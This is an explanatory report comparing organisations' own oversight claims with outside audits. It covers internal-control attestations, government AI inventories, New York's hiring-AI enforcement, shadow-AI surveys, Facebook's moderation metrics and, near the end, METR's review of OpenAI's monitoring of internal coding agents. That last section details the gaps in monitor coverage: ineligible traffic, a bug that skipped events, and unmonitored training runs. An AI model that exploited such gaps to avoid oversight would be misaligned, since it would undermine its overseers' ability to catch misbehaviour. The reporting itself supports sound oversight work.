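Calvin attributes the delay partly to deadlines. Larger companies must file their annual reports within 60 or 75 days of the year end, which leaves auditors little time to widen their tests when they discover a weakness. The auditing standards let them decide whether to do more at once, so some put off the extra tests until the next year's audit. An auditor can therefore follow the rules and still miss a flaw for a year or more. Hindsight may also explain some of the later discoveries, because once a company has announced an error, its auditor can hardly overlook the weakness behind it.

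*Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls* examined 56 companies that had to amend their clean first reports, for 2004, because their managers and auditors had missed material weaknesses. It compared these companies with 344 that had reported material weaknesses the first time.

The companies that amended their reports tended to be larger and to have fewer weaknesses, perhaps because one flaw in a big organisation is easier to overlook than ten in a small one. Their audit committees met less often. They were also more likely to use one of the Big Four, the largest audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), which seems at odds with Ge and McVay's suggestion that large firms search harder. A larger share of the fees they paid their auditors was for work other than auditing. That fits the suspicion that auditors are lenient with lucrative clients, but a correlation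 among 56 companies does not prove it.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB checks a selection of audits each year. Its most serious finding, a "Part I.A deficiency", means the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence to support it. The opinion may concern the accounts, the controls or both, as the PCAOB (2026) explains in its latest inspection report on Deloitte. The table gives the share of inspected Big Four audits with such a deficiency, from Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* and *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*.

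| Year of inspection | Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms did worse, with 2025 deficiency rates of 34 per cent at BDO and 33 per cent at Grant Thornton. Across all inspected firms, the rate was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024, according to the PCAOB. Audits of controls contributed to these figures, and the PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) lists them as an area of recurring deficiencies from 2022 to 2024.

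These rates exaggerate how often a typical audit is deficient, because the PCAOB chooses most audits for inspection by risk and only some at random. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, also points out in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the accounts were wrong or that the company had a material weakness. But investors pay auditors to have evidence, and an opinion that happens to be right without enough of it is worth little more than the managers' own.

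The sharp improvement in 2025 is hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) observes that progress sped up as the deficiency rate approached zero, when one would expect it to slow. KPMG's rate of 13 per cent was the worst of the four in 2025, but better than any of them had managed the year before. The samples are also small. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reports that PwC's rate of about 9 per cent comes from six deficient audits out of 64. Two more would have pushed it above 12 per cent.

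Accounting Today also notes that the PCAOB had a mostly new board and a reorganised inspection programme. Audits may have improved, or inspectors may have become more lenient, and we can't tell which from the published rates.

### The exemption and its price in 2026

The threshold of $75 million still exists, but since 2020 revenue has mattered as well. GAO set out the rules in force in June 2025:

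| Type of company | Managers must assess controls | Auditor must attest |
|---|---|---|
| Float below $75 million | Yes | No |
| Float from $75 million to just under $700 million, revenue below $100 million | Yes | No |
| Float from $75 million to just under $700 million, revenue of $100 million or more | Yes | Yes |
| Float of $700 million or more | Yes | Yes |
| Emerging growth company (revenue below $1.235 billion, for up to five years) | Yes | No |

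The SEC's proposal to raise the threshold to $2 billion would exempt another 1,596 companies, about 60 per cent of those that now need an attestation, though some of these are banks whose auditors would still have to attest under separate banking rules. The proposal had not taken effect by late 2026, and the SEC's *Comments on Enhancement of Emerging Growth Company Accommodations* (2026) shows that officials were still meeting interested parties in November.

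The extra audit fees are now moderate for most companies. GAO examined 98 companies that lost their exemption between 2019 and 2023, and found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13 per cent, in the year of the change. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies pay their auditors for a rehearsal. They rose by a median of $47,000 the year after. GAO warns that its sample does not represent all public companies. In 2019 the SEC estimated the total cost of attestation, including audit fees, at $210,000 per company per year. Umesh reports that the SEC's plans put more than $400 million in fees at risk, which works out at roughly $250,000 for each newly exempt company.

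A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that auditors spent 3,000 hours testing the company's controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024, and that their fees rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the PCAOB's growing demands. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

The SEC estimates that less than 6 per cent of exempt companies voluntarily bought an attestation in 2024, and takes this as a sign that most think the costs outweigh the benefits. But managers make that decision, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to invite an auditor in. Attestations also help investors in other companies, who can trust the market more, but no single company takes that benefit into account. When Cindy Alexander and others surveyed company insiders in 2008 and 2009, those who answered the question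 about net benefits thought that the benefits of attestation outweighed the costs, especially once their companies had some experience with it.

The companies the SEC wants to exempt are bigger than those in nearly all of this research. The SEC argues that they have less need for an auditor's check because analysts, journalists and large investors already watch them closely. It also concedes that their controls may be strong partly because auditors have been testing them for years. Georgiev (2026), a law professor at the University of Miami, objects that Congress made the exemption for emerging growth companies temporary, whereas the proposal would make exemption from attestation the permanent default for most public companies.

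If each attestation adds $219,000 in fees and 5.8 per cent of them are adverse, companies spend about $3.8 million in extra fees for every adverse opinion. Adverse opinions alone would not justify that expense. Much of the value presumably comes from weaknesses that companies repair before the year end because they know an auditor is coming, but nobody has a reliable figure for those repairs. The evidence that attestation improves controls is strongest for the first few years, when it also raised audit fees by half or more. It now raises them by closer to an eighth, but it is hard to show that established companies still get better controls for the money.

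## What have auditors found about governments' oversight of their own AI?

Audit firms had recorded who found each flaw in financial controls, so researchers could measure what managers missed. Nobody seems to keep such records for AI. The nearest equivalent is the work of public auditors, who can examine a government agency without an invitation and usually publish the agency's reply alongside their findings.

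Legislators request many public-sector audits, presumably because they already suspect a problem. The audited agencies are therefore not a random sample, and the findings are better evidence of how self-assessments go wrong than of how often they do.

### Face recognition that belonged to someone else

A police agency can use AI it doesn't own, such as face recognition software, which compares a photo of an unknown person with a large collection of photos and returns possible matches. A federal officer with an account at Clearview AI, a company that offers these searches, can upload a photo from a phone, or can ask a state or local police force to run the search.

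GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed 42 agencies that employ law enforcement officers. Its report *Facial Recognition Technology* (2021) reports that 14 of them had used facial recognition systems from outside the federal government in criminal investigations, and that 13 of those 14 had no way of tracking which systems their staff used. The exception, Immigration and Customs Enforcement, was still setting up its tracking procedure, which included a list of approved systems and log-in sheets for supervisors to check.

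Officials at one agency first told GAO that its employees did not use outside systems. The agency then polled its staff and learned they had run more than 1,000 searches on one. The officials may well have believed their first answer, because the agency did not track such use. Another agency also had to poll its field staff. They answered from memory, and the agency's officials warned GAO that the result might be incomplete.

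Some agencies thought that tracking their staff's use of other organisations' systems was somebody else's job. The criminal investigation division of the Internal Revenue Service, the federal tax authority, told GAO that it did not track these systems because it did not own them. The Postal Inspection Service said that the owners were responsible for governing their use. An agency that doesn't know which systems its staff use can't check how accurate they are, or what their owners do with photos of suspects.

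GAO's count may be too low. GAO asked about two years of outside use instead of five because some agencies had warned that staff would rely on memory. It still depended on what agencies told it, and some of the 22 agencies that reported no face recognition may have made the same mistake as the agency that discovered 1,000 searches.

GAO recommended that each of the 13 agencies start tracking the outside systems and then assess their risks. Twelve agreed with both recommendations, and the Postal Service agreed with one and partly agreed with the other. The table shows their progress as of March 2026, according to GAO.

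| Status in March 2026 | Tracking outside systems | Assessing their risks |
|---|---|---|
| Done | 11 agencies | 6 agencies |
| Partly done | 2 agencies | None |
| Not done | None | 3 agencies |
| No longer needed, because the agency said it had stopped using outside systems | None | 4 agencies |

This is progress, though some of it was slow. The State Department's Bureau of Diplomatic Security did not issue its policy until August 2025, more than four years after the audit. The two agencies that had only partly complied, the Drug Enforcement Administration and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives, were waiting for a final policy from the Justice Department, which had paused work on it.

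Tracking may also have discouraged use. In December 2022, for example, the IRS division began requiring a director's approval for every use of face recognition, and officials said in 2024 that nobody had used an outside system since.

However, several of the new procedures rely on officers to report their own use of outside systems. Postal inspectors must enter the system's name, the date and the case number each time they use one. The Capitol Police told GAO that their tracking had not picked up any use of outside systems. Officers may have stopped using them or stopped reporting it, and the log would be empty either way. An auditor could check by asking the systems' owners for their search records.

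### Missing entries in federal inventories

Most federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI every year. An executive order introduced the requirement in December 2020, and Congress wrote it into law two years later. Agencies list "use cases", the specific ways they use or plan to use AI, such as spotting fraud in loan applications.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined the AI inventories of 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty agencies listed about 1,200 use cases in total, about 200 of which were already in operation. The other three reported none. Only five of the 20 gave complete information about every entry. The other 15 left out required details or got them wrong, and two inventories included items that the agencies later decided were not AI.

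GAO recommended that those 15 agencies correct their inventories. Most agreed, but by mid-2024 GAO had not marked the recommendation as complete for any of them.

That review mainly tested whether agencies had filled in the forms properly. Systems missing from the list matter more for oversight, and GAO has since looked for them at individual agencies.

The IRS's AI inventory grew from 10 use cases in August 2022 to 126 active ones in June 2025. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), auditors read other IRS documents and interviewed officials to find AI that the inventory left out. They found that it omitted several AI tools that the criminal investigation unit had for gathering online information to build criminal cases. In a related audit, GAO had found that the inventory also omitted the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities.

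IRS policy already required the internal inventory to cover all AI. The officials responsible for the missing tools knew about the policy but did not realise that it applied to AI from contractors. The criminal investigators also worried about revealing their methods to people outside law enforcement. In 2021, the same part of the IRS had told GAO that it did not track face recognition systems it did not own. It had fixed that problem for face recognition, but apparently not for other AI it did not own.

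The criminal investigators planned to add seven use cases, and the IRS began adding two for ID.me. If those nine were the only ones missing, the inventory held about 93 per cent of the agency's AI use cases. That is a good result for a self-reported list, but it is an upper limit, since GAO described the omissions as examples and did not try to find every one. The percentage also counts all use cases equally. Seven of the nine known omissions were the criminal investigators' tools, and software that helps to build a criminal case against someone deserves more oversight than software that helps a programmer write code.

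GAO also found at least one flaw in 62 of the listed entries, and more than a quarter of use cases had no stated benefit. The IRS had suspended its quality checks in early 2025 after losing staff. Its officials said they would rather receive a partial entry than none, which seems sensible if the alternative is not knowing about a system.

Some of the disagreements were about how to count. One entry covered a model the IRS had built to choose tax returns for research audits and later used in two other units to look for non-compliance. GAO wanted separate entries because each use affects different taxpayers. IRS officials thought one was enough because the uses had a similar goal. Either approach is defensible, but the choice changes the denominator of any coverage figure. The IRS accepted all eight of GAO's recommendations, and in February 2026 it published a policy that explains when contractors'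 AI counts.

According to GAO's *AI in Small Business Contracting*, the Small Business Administration adopted a machine-learning model in 2021 to prevent fraud in pandemic loans, but its officials believed that the agency had no AI to report publicly from 2021 to 2023. They missed the model because they had not asked about AI outside the office of the chief information officer.

In 2024 the US Small Business Administration (SBA) introduced a form for collecting AI use cases from the whole agency and compiled an internal list of 21. It never published the list, and no current employee could tell the Government Accountability Office why. The SBA's first public inventory appeared in March 2026 and listed seven early-stage projects. The agency agreed to write down who is responsible for the inventory and how to produce it. Its experience suggests that a report of no AI use needs at least as much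 checking as a long list of uses.

### A complete form and a claim nobody has tested

An inventory can satisfy the rules but reveal little about whether anyone oversees the systems in it. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) was one of the 15 agencies that GAO had told to correct their inventories. In February 2026, GAO found that DHS's latest inventory contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026).

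One entry describes Mobile Fortify, an app that ICE officers use to check people's faces and fingerprints. To the form's question about whether the agency monitors the tool for harm to privacy and civil rights, ICE answered "Yes, sufficient monitoring protocols have been established", but it gave no monitoring results or error rate. ICE also states that it does not own, train, test or evaluate the models, which another part of DHS operates. In 2021, ICE told GAO that it would run informal tests on the face recognition it borrowed from outside the federal government.

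Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the inventory does not give the public enough detail to judge the risks of particular systems. This doesn't contradict GAO's finding, because GAO had checked only whether the required information was there and had not assessed the monitoring itself.

EconoTimes reports that the DHS inspector general had earlier found 66 AI use cases that the department kept off its public list without a formal justification. Officials inside the department could presumably see them, so the omissions weakened outside scrutiny more than internal oversight.

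The Pentagon has a similar gap between listing AI and monitoring it. It had counted 378 AI use cases by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO's October 2026 report on the Department of Defense. But the office overseeing responsible AI use had filled only three of its 10 authorised posts, Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

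GAO also asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. In three cases, respondents were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Ten projects are too few to represent 378, but it is worrying that people answering an auditor's questions about a particular project didn't know.

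### New York State's short list

New York's state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, audited AI oversight at four state agencies before the state had published any AI inventory. Bay News 9's *DiNapoli audit finds state agencies largely flying solo with AI* (2025) reports that the agencies were using AI with insufficient guidance. Staff at the Office for the Aging were not sure whether the state's AI policy applied to their AI companion device for older people. Only the Department of Motor Vehicles had its own AI policy, but the department had exempted its face recognition system, which the state's guidelines clearly counted as AI. BABL AI's *DiNapoli Audit Warns of Gaps in AI Oversight* adds that none of the four regularly audited its AI for accuracy or bias.

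The auditors correctly predicted that the state's first inventory would not capture all of its AI. In the inventory, published on 30 December 2025, only 13 of roughly 100 agencies reported AI that could directly affect the public, listing 19 programs between them. Journalists at New York Focus compared the inventory with contracts and other public information for *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use* (Zou, 2026). The table lists some of their findings.

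| AI system | Who uses it | In the inventory? |
|---|---|---|
| Face recognition to detect fraud | Department of Motor Vehicles | No |
| Dataminr, which watches for threats | Department of Homeland Security and Emergency Services | Yes |
| Dataminr | State Police | No |
| Software to monitor and train caseworkers | A subcontractor of the Office of Children and Family Services | No |
| Chatbots that help to handle large numbers of calls | At least seven county social services departments | No |

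Nobody knows how many of the other agencies use AI that affects the public, so the figure of 13 in 100 isn't a coverage rate. Some of the omissions may be legitimate. Agencies can ask to keep a system off the public list for privacy or safety reasons, and the State Police would not say whether they had submitted anything. The state deliberately left out purely internal tools. Onondaga County said it had not taken part in the first round but would join the next.

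These reasons don't easily explain why the face recognition system is missing from the inventory. The Department of Motor Vehicles has used the system since 2010 and has publicised it. The department reported two other AI tools, which verify documents and translate forms, so it had not overlooked the inventory. Almost nine months before the inventory came out, the comptroller's auditors had also criticised the department for exempting the face recognition system from its AI policy.

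Vague rules caused some of the trouble. Clara Langevin of the Federation of American Scientists told Zou that agencies could reasonably disagree about whether software that ranks permit applications affects the public. The Division of Criminal Justice Services is not in the inventory because the state's technology office decided that the division used nothing that met the definition of AI. Yet local police have spent the division's grants on AI-powered licence plate readers, and the division doesn't track what AI its grant recipients use.

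State officials published the inventory with a warning that the technology office had not independently validated the entries. Dru Rai, who runs that office, told a budget hearing, "I would guess the list is smaller than it should be". The office has since given agencies more training and documentation. But its revised policy of June 2026 applies to "state agencies" instead of "state entities", and the office has not explained whether bodies such as the Metropolitan Transportation Authority still have to report. The revision also dropped a rule that required certain agencies to assess the risks of their AI jointly with the office. The next inventory is due on 30 December 2026.

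Zou reports that, according to California, none of the state's agencies used AI in a high-risk way in 2025, although several of their programs had caused public controversy. The state may avoid risky AI, or its agencies may interpret "high-risk" narrowly. The controversies make the second explanation more likely, but they don't prove it.

Langevin thinks the federal government has done better than New York because its criteria are more detailed and its agencies review their entries in several stages. The IRS results give her some support. GAO found important gaps in the IRS list, but that list had 126 use cases for a single agency, while New York's had 19 for the whole state.

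### The department that said it did not use AI

The New York State Comptroller's office examined a sample of New York City agencies, covering January 2019 to November 2022, and concluded that the city lacked "an effective AI governance framework", according to City & State's *State comptroller* (2023). Agencies had to report certain kinds of AI once a year, but no rules governed how they used it.

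The city's Department of Buildings told the auditors that it had no AI policy because it did not use AI. However, it let the inspectors who check the fronts of buildings use AI tools to look for defects, in addition to inspecting by hand. Inspectors check buildings of more than six storeys every five years, and if they miss a defect, masonry can fall on a pedestrian. According to The Forum, a local newspaper, the department did not require inspectors to report whether they had used AI.

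The department's claim may have been true of the software on its own computers. The auditors pointed out that inspectors could use AI, but did not prove that any had. The department had no way of knowing whether any had, so it could not reasonably claim that its work involved no AI. It had left the inspectors out of the population, much as the IRS investigators left out their contractors' tools.

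The comptroller's office published a follow-up on the city on 27 August 2026. By April 2026, the city had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from 2023, according to Smart Cities Dive. It had not yet set requirements for approving AI tools or procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias, and agencies still did not agree on what counted as AI.

The city had made some progress by writing definitions, issuing preliminary guidance on generative AI, setting up a steering committee and starting to develop a risk assessment process. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that some risk assessments were voluntary and that the city still had no complete inventory. It relied on agencies to report their own tools, as it had in 2023.

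A spokesperson for the city's technology office replied that its annual report in March had documented a record number of algorithmic tools. That could mean agencies had become more thorough, or only that they were using more AI. The city would need to know how many tools it had missed in earlier years to tell which.

City law also required the city to open an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools and take complaints from the public. By late August the city had budgeted for six posts but announced nothing further about the office's work. If the office searches for tools itself, the city will no longer depend entirely on what agencies choose to report.

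### One problem or seventeen?

New York City also oversees how private employers use AI, and here auditors repeated an agency's review on the same companies. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) sets out what an employer must do:

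- hire an independent auditor every year to test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity
- publish a summary of the latest test on its website
- tell candidates that it will use the tool and what the tool assesses, and let them request an alternative

To test for bias, the auditor works out what share of each group the tool selects, then divides that by the highest share for any group. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A ratio well below 1 suggests that the tool may put that group at a disadvantage.

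The law applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. An employer who treats the score as one factor among several may decide that the law doesn't apply, and outsiders can't easily check this.

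New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 and can impose penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It reviewed 32 companies that had published bias audits and found one problem. The state comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 companies and found at least 17 potential problems. According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, these concerned the quality of the bias audits, the independence of the people who carried them out, the data and methods, and how companies published the results.

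If the one problem the department found was among the auditors' 17, the department had caught about 6 per cent of them. Even the managers in Bedard and Graham's data did much better, finding about a quarter of the flaws that remained at year end. The comparison is loose, because the 17 are potential violations that no court has confirmed, and auditors who set out to test an enforcement agency have some incentive to count doubtful cases. But removing a few doubtful cases would not close a gap this wide. The department had not followed its own formal workbook for investigations and had not consulted the city's technology experts when judging possible violations.

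The department also took its list of 32 companies from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified them because they had posted bias audits. A company that ignored the law and posted nothing would not have been on the list, so neither review could detect the most basic violation.

For those companies the department relied mainly on complaints, and it received very few. The auditors tested the system by phoning the city's 311 hotline with complaints about hiring software. Three quarters of their calls never reached the department. One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer that had supposedly broken the law. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) points out that the department had not checked whether its complaint system worked. The low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that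 employers were complying.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted 10 of the auditors' 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the technology office and examine bias audits more carefully. But it declined to research why so few people complain, to set up a process for finding violations nobody has complained about, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had identified. Without those steps, the department will struggle to find out whether non-compliance is widespread.

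## How do companies' claims about AI oversight compare with outside evidence?

Private companies rarely face auditors like these. Outsiders mostly have to rely on surveys and on the few cases where a company published a coverage figure that someone else later examined.

### What executives believe and what staff do

Okta sells software that controls which people and programs can log in to a company's systems. For Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), a research firm surveyed 292 executives and 492 office workers in seven countries. Ninety per cent of the executives were confident that their organisation could see which AI tools were in use. But 52 per cent of the workers admitted using AI tools for work without approval, and 24 per cent did so regularly. Of those who used unapproved tools, 39 per cent had shared confidential company documents with AI and more than 20 per cent had shared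 passwords or other login details.

Executives' confidence did not closely match their staff's behaviour. British executives were the most confident, at 96 per cent, although 55 per cent of British workers had used unapproved tools. Canadian executives were the least confident, at 82 per cent, and slightly fewer Canadian workers (50 per cent) had used such tools. The share of workers who had used them ranged from 31 per cent in France and 32 per cent in Germany to 67 per cent in the United States. If the workers were spread across countries like the whole sample, only about 50 were German, so the German figure could easily be off by a dozen points, but its difference from the US figure is too large to be chance.

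Heimdal, another security company, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals in the United States and Britain. In the US, 29 per cent of senior executives said their organisation had AI risk under control, against 7 per cent of the mid-level staff who manage it. TechRound (2026), which carried the results as a paid press release, gives British figures of 18 and 11 per cent. As expected, executives were more confident than staff, but most of the American executives (71 per cent) did not say the risk was under control. The executives Okta surveyed look much more confident, probably because Okta asked them about something easier. A manager can know about every AI tool in the company and still think the risk is not under control.

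The last of the five conditions for oversight is that someone can act in time. ISACA, a professional association whose members include IT auditors and security staff, asked 681 professionals in Europe how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system after a security incident. Of these, 59 per cent did not know, and only 21 per cent said it could do so within half an hour. A third said their organisation does not require staff to disclose when they have used AI in their work, according to ISACA's *Most organisations cannot say how quickly they could halt an AI system* (2026). The title overstates the poll's results, because a privacy specialist may not know how to shut down a system when a colleague in operations does.

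### Why these surveys prove less than their headlines

Most of the surveys' sponsors sell products or services that address the problems they report. Okta advises companies to look for unapproved AI and recommends one of its own products for the job. ISACA, which offers training and credentials, concludes that companies need more professionals with the right expertise. The figures may well be accurate, but a sponsor chooses which questions to ask and which findings to emphasise.

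Okta's survey design probably raised its figure for unapproved use. Every worker in its sample had used AI in the previous three months, so the 52 per cent leaves out employees who don't use AI. The survey also asked whether workers had *ever* used a tool without "explicit approval" from IT or security. Someone who once tried a chatbot on a manager's recommendation would have to answer yes. The 24 per cent who regularly use unapproved tools are a better guide to how much AI use is outside companies' control.

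The executives and the workers may also come from different companies. Heimdal's press release describes a divide "inside the same organisations", but a survey of individuals can't establish that unless it recruits both groups from the same employers. Both groups could be right if the executives who agreed to answer came mainly from well-run companies and the workers from badly run ones. The two samples also measure different things, because each executive answers for a whole company, whatever its size, while each worker answers only for one person.

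Comparing two answers from the same executives avoids that problem. In Okta's survey, 90 per cent of executives were confident in their visibility of AI tools, and 58 per cent said that their organisation had had an AI-related security incident or close call in the past year. At least 48 per cent must therefore have been confident despite reporting an incident or close call (90 + 58 − 100). This doesn't prove them wrong, because an executive has to notice an incident to report it.

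A survey for CultureAI, a company that sells tools for controlling AI use, found that 72 per cent of 300 technology, security and risk leaders believed they had full visibility of AI use, while 65 per cent had detected unauthorised use. These figures are consistent, since a company that can see its AI use will detect the unauthorised part of it, but IT Security Guru's *65% of Organisations Still Detect Unauthorised Shadow AI Despite Visibility Optimism* (2026) treats them as a contradiction. The companies that have detected no unauthorised use are more worrying, because some may be unable to detect it. More than a third of the leaders said they had no dedicated means of detecting AI, so at least 5 per cent of all those surveyed must have claimed full visibility without one. The true share could be much larger.

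Heimdal's results suggest that teams worry more when they can see more of how AI is used. Among British teams with full visibility of AI use, 56 per cent named data leaks as a top concern, compared with 27 per cent of those with no visibility. But worrying about leaks may instead lead teams to pay for monitoring.

Together, the surveys are decent evidence that unapproved AI use is common and that senior people are more comfortable than the staff below them. They can't show what share of AI use a typical company misses, because that would require comparing an executive's answer with records from the same company.

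### Facebook's 97 per cent

Facebook ran into the problem of misleading coverage figures earlier than most companies. In its case the AI does the monitoring, searching people's posts for violations of the company's rules. In 2021 Facebook said that, of the hate speech it removed, its systems had found about 97 per cent before any user reported it. That October the Wall Street Journal reported on internal documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen, in which Facebook's own staff estimated that the company was removing only 3 to 5 per cent of the hate speech that users saw.

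Both figures can be true because they are shares of different totals. Suppose users post 1,000 hateful messages, each seen by the same number of people, and Facebook removes 40 of them. Its software found 39 of the 40 before anyone reported them, and a user reported the other one.

| | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of removed posts that software found first | 39 ÷ 40 | 97.5% |
| Share of all hateful posts that Facebook removed | 40 ÷ 1,000 | 4% |
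| Share of all hateful posts that software found and Facebook removed | 39 ÷ 1,000 | 3.9% |

Many people who heard "97 per cent" probably thought it answered the question in the bottom row. The 960 posts that Facebook left up don't affect the 97.5 per cent. Facebook could have raised its figure to 100 per cent by ignoring every complaint from users.

Facebook replied that removals were the wrong measure. Guy Rosen, the executive in charge of this work, wrote that the company also shows posts to fewer people when they are probably hateful but it isn't certain enough to delete them. He preferred to measure prevalence, the share of all views on Facebook that are of hate speech. By that measure, hate speech had fallen by almost half in nine months, to about 5 in every 10,000 views.

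This is a fair reply, and prevalence is the better statistic. To estimate it, Facebook samples views and has two people judge each post, with a third to settle disagreements, so the estimate can include hate speech that the software missed. It still depends on Facebook's definition of hate speech and on its reviewers, and the sampling leaves out some languages and parts of the site. Prevalence also can't show how well the software works. If hateful posts are a small part of what people look at anyway, prevalence will be low even when Facebook removes hardly any of them.

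### What EY confirmed

Facebook had promised an outside check before the leak. It announced one in August 2020 and chose EY, one of the Big Four audit firms, in May 2021 (Sarang, 2020, *Independent Audit of Community Standards Enforcement Report Metrics*). The company, by then renamed Meta, published the result in May 2022. EY examined the last quarter of 2021 and gave reasonable assurance, the higher of the two levels that accountants offer. Its opinion appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), beside these figures for Facebook.

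| Type of content | Pieces Facebook acted on | Share found before a user reported it | Share of all views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 17.4 million | 95.9% | 0.02 to 0.03% |
| Bullying and harassment | 8.2 million | 58.8% | 0.11 to 0.12% |
| Violent and graphic content | 25.2 million | 99.5% | 0.03 to 0.04% |

EY concluded that Meta had calculated the figures correctly by its own published criteria, and that the controls over the calculation were sound. EY explicitly gave no opinion on how Meta identifies, labels or acts on content that breaks the rules, so its attestation could not show whether Facebook was catching 4 per cent of hate speech or 90 per cent.

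EY seems to have done a serious job within those limits. Sarang, a manager at Meta, describes in *Community Standards Enforcement Report Assessment Results* how EY recalculated figures, inspected evidence and had access to dozens of employees. Sarang also wrote that "no company should grade its own homework", but EY was checking whether Meta had calculated its figures correctly, and Meta had still made the assessments behind them.

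Meta made the metric more likely to be misread by calling the share found before a user report "an indicator of how effectively we detected violations". That is doubtful, because the 58.8 per cent rate for bullying could mean that the software is bad at recognising bullying, or that victims report it quickly and Facebook acts on their reports.

### OpenAI's 99.9 per cent

OpenAI uses AI models to read records of what its internal coding agents do and to flag signs of misbehaviour. In March 2026 it said it monitored 99.9 per cent of its internal coding traffic. SecurityBrief New Zealand reported that the remainder came mainly from custom or local setups, and that OpenAI was working to monitor that traffic too.

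Two outside researchers later worked inside OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. One came from METR, a nonprofit that assesses risks from advanced AI, and the other from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to OpenAI's code and to about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. In October, METR published estimates in a short account that OpenAI had the right to redact. Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) sets out those estimates.

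| Source | Figure | Share of what? | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 99.9% monitored | Internal coding traffic | March 2026 |
| METR | 99.2% eligible for monitoring | Traffic from internal agents using Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Up to 21 July 2026 |
| METR | 75 to 94% eligible for monitoring | All internal agent traffic from models at least as strong as GPT-5.5 that passed through the Responses API, one of OpenAI's channels for sending requests to models | Up to 21 July 2026 |
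| METR | About 10% unmonitored | Eligible Codex traffic | May to July 2026 |

METR's estimate was close to OpenAI's claim for the narrow total that OpenAI had chosen. The difference between 99.9 and 99.2 per cent could come from growth in unusual setups since March, or from a slight difference in counting. But the lower figure still implies an uncovered share at least eight times as large, which matters if the riskier work happens in the unusual setups.

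However, "eligible" means only that OpenAI intended the traffic to reach a monitor. Errors, bugs or an overloaded system could still stop it from arriving. For a few months, OpenAI's monitoring skipped one type of event in Codex sessions. METR estimated that this left about a tenth of eligible Codex traffic unmonitored, with substantial uncertainty because OpenAI had not logged the data needed to calculate the figure. If 99.2 per cent was eligible and the monitor missed a tenth of that, actual coverage of Codex was about 89 per cent. OpenAI's staff had found the problem before the researchers arrived, and they fixed it during the visit.

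The March claim may have been true when OpenAI made it, because METR's estimate of the missing tenth begins in May. But someone who read "99.9 per cent" in March and relied on it in June would have been badly wrong, and could not have discovered this from the figure alone.

The larger difference comes from counting a broader class of agent traffic. METR estimated that between 6 and 25 per cent of this traffic was not meant to reach a monitor, and it reported "substantial uncertainty in both directions". Since nearly all the Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring, most of the ineligible traffic must have come from other agents. If Codex made up half of the broader class, for example, between 51 and 89 per cent of the rest would have been eligible. The half is only an illustrative assumption, but any larger share for Codex would imply lower coverage of the rest.

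METR's wider total still left out agents on a separate service that OpenAI's researchers use to run models, because METR could not work out how much traffic that service carried. At the start of the visit, OpenAI was also not monitoring training runs in which models learn by trial and error, although METR heard that OpenAI had monitored some of this activity between March and June. Nobody outside OpenAI can therefore calculate what share of all its internal AI activity was monitored.

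People soon drop these qualifications when they repeat the number. A Reuters story, published in Claims Journal as *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026), reports that 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's "internal AI agent traffic" came from strong models, but does not mention that the estimate covered only one channel.

METR's findings were partly reassuring because the information it saw suggested that the monitor failed on less than 0.2 per cent of the requests it received, so most of the requests it missed had never reached it. METR also found weaknesses in the monitor itself. OpenAI told METR that it had patched all of those affecting its production safeguards and had significantly changed the monitoring system's intended coverage. METR has not checked either statement, and its estimates don't describe the current system.

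### Anthropic's five rates

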